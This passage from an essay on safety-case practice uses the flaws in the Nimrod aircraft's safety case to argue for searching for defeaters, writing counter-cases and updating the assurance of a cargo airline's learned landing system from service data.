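The UK set up the Military Aviation Authority after the review, according to DE&S, the country's defence equipment organisation. The Authority summarises the errors in the safety case. The safety case wrongly recorded the compartment as having a fire detection and suppression system. It described the hot pipe as in use only during engine start, although crews used it routinely in flight. It estimated the rate of fuel coupling leaks at one per million flying hours, although the fleet had recorded 30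 a year as early as 1988. It also left 40 per cent of the hazards open.

Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. The cargo airline could make the same mistake after a few hundred thousand good landings. Aircrew or maintenance staff could have corrected several of the Nimrod errors, but Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that none of those at the aircraft's base had taken part. The cargo airline's captains should therefore help write the claims about their own work.

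The accident is strong evidence that a safety case can hide a hazard, but one accident cannot show how often this happens. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted to keep them but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. But evidence that they work is also limited, and *Safety Cases*, a review of the research, calls for studies of how far, and in what circumstances, the methods meet their users' needs.

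### Looking for evidence against a claim

Independent review is the usual remedy for bias among a safety case's authors, but reviewers can share that bias, as a contributor to a system-safety mailing list argued in the discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. The contributor preferred detailed rules based on past experience. These would help less with a learned landing function, because there is little experience to base them on. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, adds that outside reviewers usually take part only occasionally, mostly near the end.

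Hawkins proposes that developers stop after each step of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong. These reasons, often called defeaters, come in two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording in which the monitor missed a failure in low sun. An undercutting defeater removes a reason to believe the claim. For instance, if engineers created all 2,995 test failures by blurring camera images, the monitor may still be excellent, but the test provides little evidence that it detects other kinds of failure.

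*Assurance 2.0* proposes documenting the search for defeaters in the safety case, and sometimes writing a counter-case arguing that the main claim is false. The cargo airline could pay a separate team to argue that the fleet will have a hazardous landing within a year. The team would probably start with shared causes of failure, since a monitor that missed 10 per cent of failures would allow about two such landings.

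Developers should also record the doubts that remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes doubts about the reasoning and evidence from doubts about the system's operating environment. Software may help find the first kind. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes rules for detecting claims that contradict one another, but a program cannot detect a hazard that nobody has written down.

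These replies reduce confirmation bias but don't eliminate it, because people still decide which doubts to pursue and when to stop. Developers can make this discretion harder to abuse by agreeing before a test which results would defeat a claim. For example, they could agree that a single missed failure in low sun will suspend landings in those conditions, which would make it harder to dismiss such a miss as bad luck.

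### Updating the case from service data

A safety case can also become false after approval. Haddon-Cave complained that many sit on shelves once complete, and the Military Aviation Authority notes that the full Nimrod case was available from only one computer terminal. Hawkins includes a stage for deciding when a change in the system or its operation requires an update. Zheng and colleagues would revise their versioned assumptions as operational evidence accumulates.

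For the cargo aeroplane, engineers could link each claim to a measurement and a limit. They would measure the aeroplane's upward acceleration during every abandoned landing. If it fell below the 0.7 metres per second squared used in the proof, a program would mark the claim about the backup controller as unsupported and alert the airline.

Service data can reveal a bad assumption much sooner than it can confirm a good one. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that shared causes make the monitor miss 10 per cent of failures, and a 95 per cent chance that it misses only 1 in 1,000. The fleet has 20 failures in a year. The chance of at least one miss is 88 per cent under the first belief and 2 per cent under the second. If a miss occurs, the probability of the bad monitor rises to

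0.05 × 0.88 / (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 70 per cent.

A year without a miss would reduce it to less than 1 per cent. But to confirm a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 from service data alone, engineers would need to observe 2,995 failures, which would take about 150 years.

Waiting for the monitor to miss a failure is also dangerous, because only the supervisor can then prevent an accident. Engineers should look for earlier signs, such as the monitor still catching every failure but with less height to spare each month. They should also check that the data is complete, because a broken recorder can make a month look free of misses.

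An automatic update should be able to restrict the landing function but never to give it more authority. A program could stop landings in low sun as soon as the evidence weakened. Before those landings resume, people who did not build the function should review the reasons for allowing them again, because a long run of good landings can create false confidence, as the Nimrod's record did.
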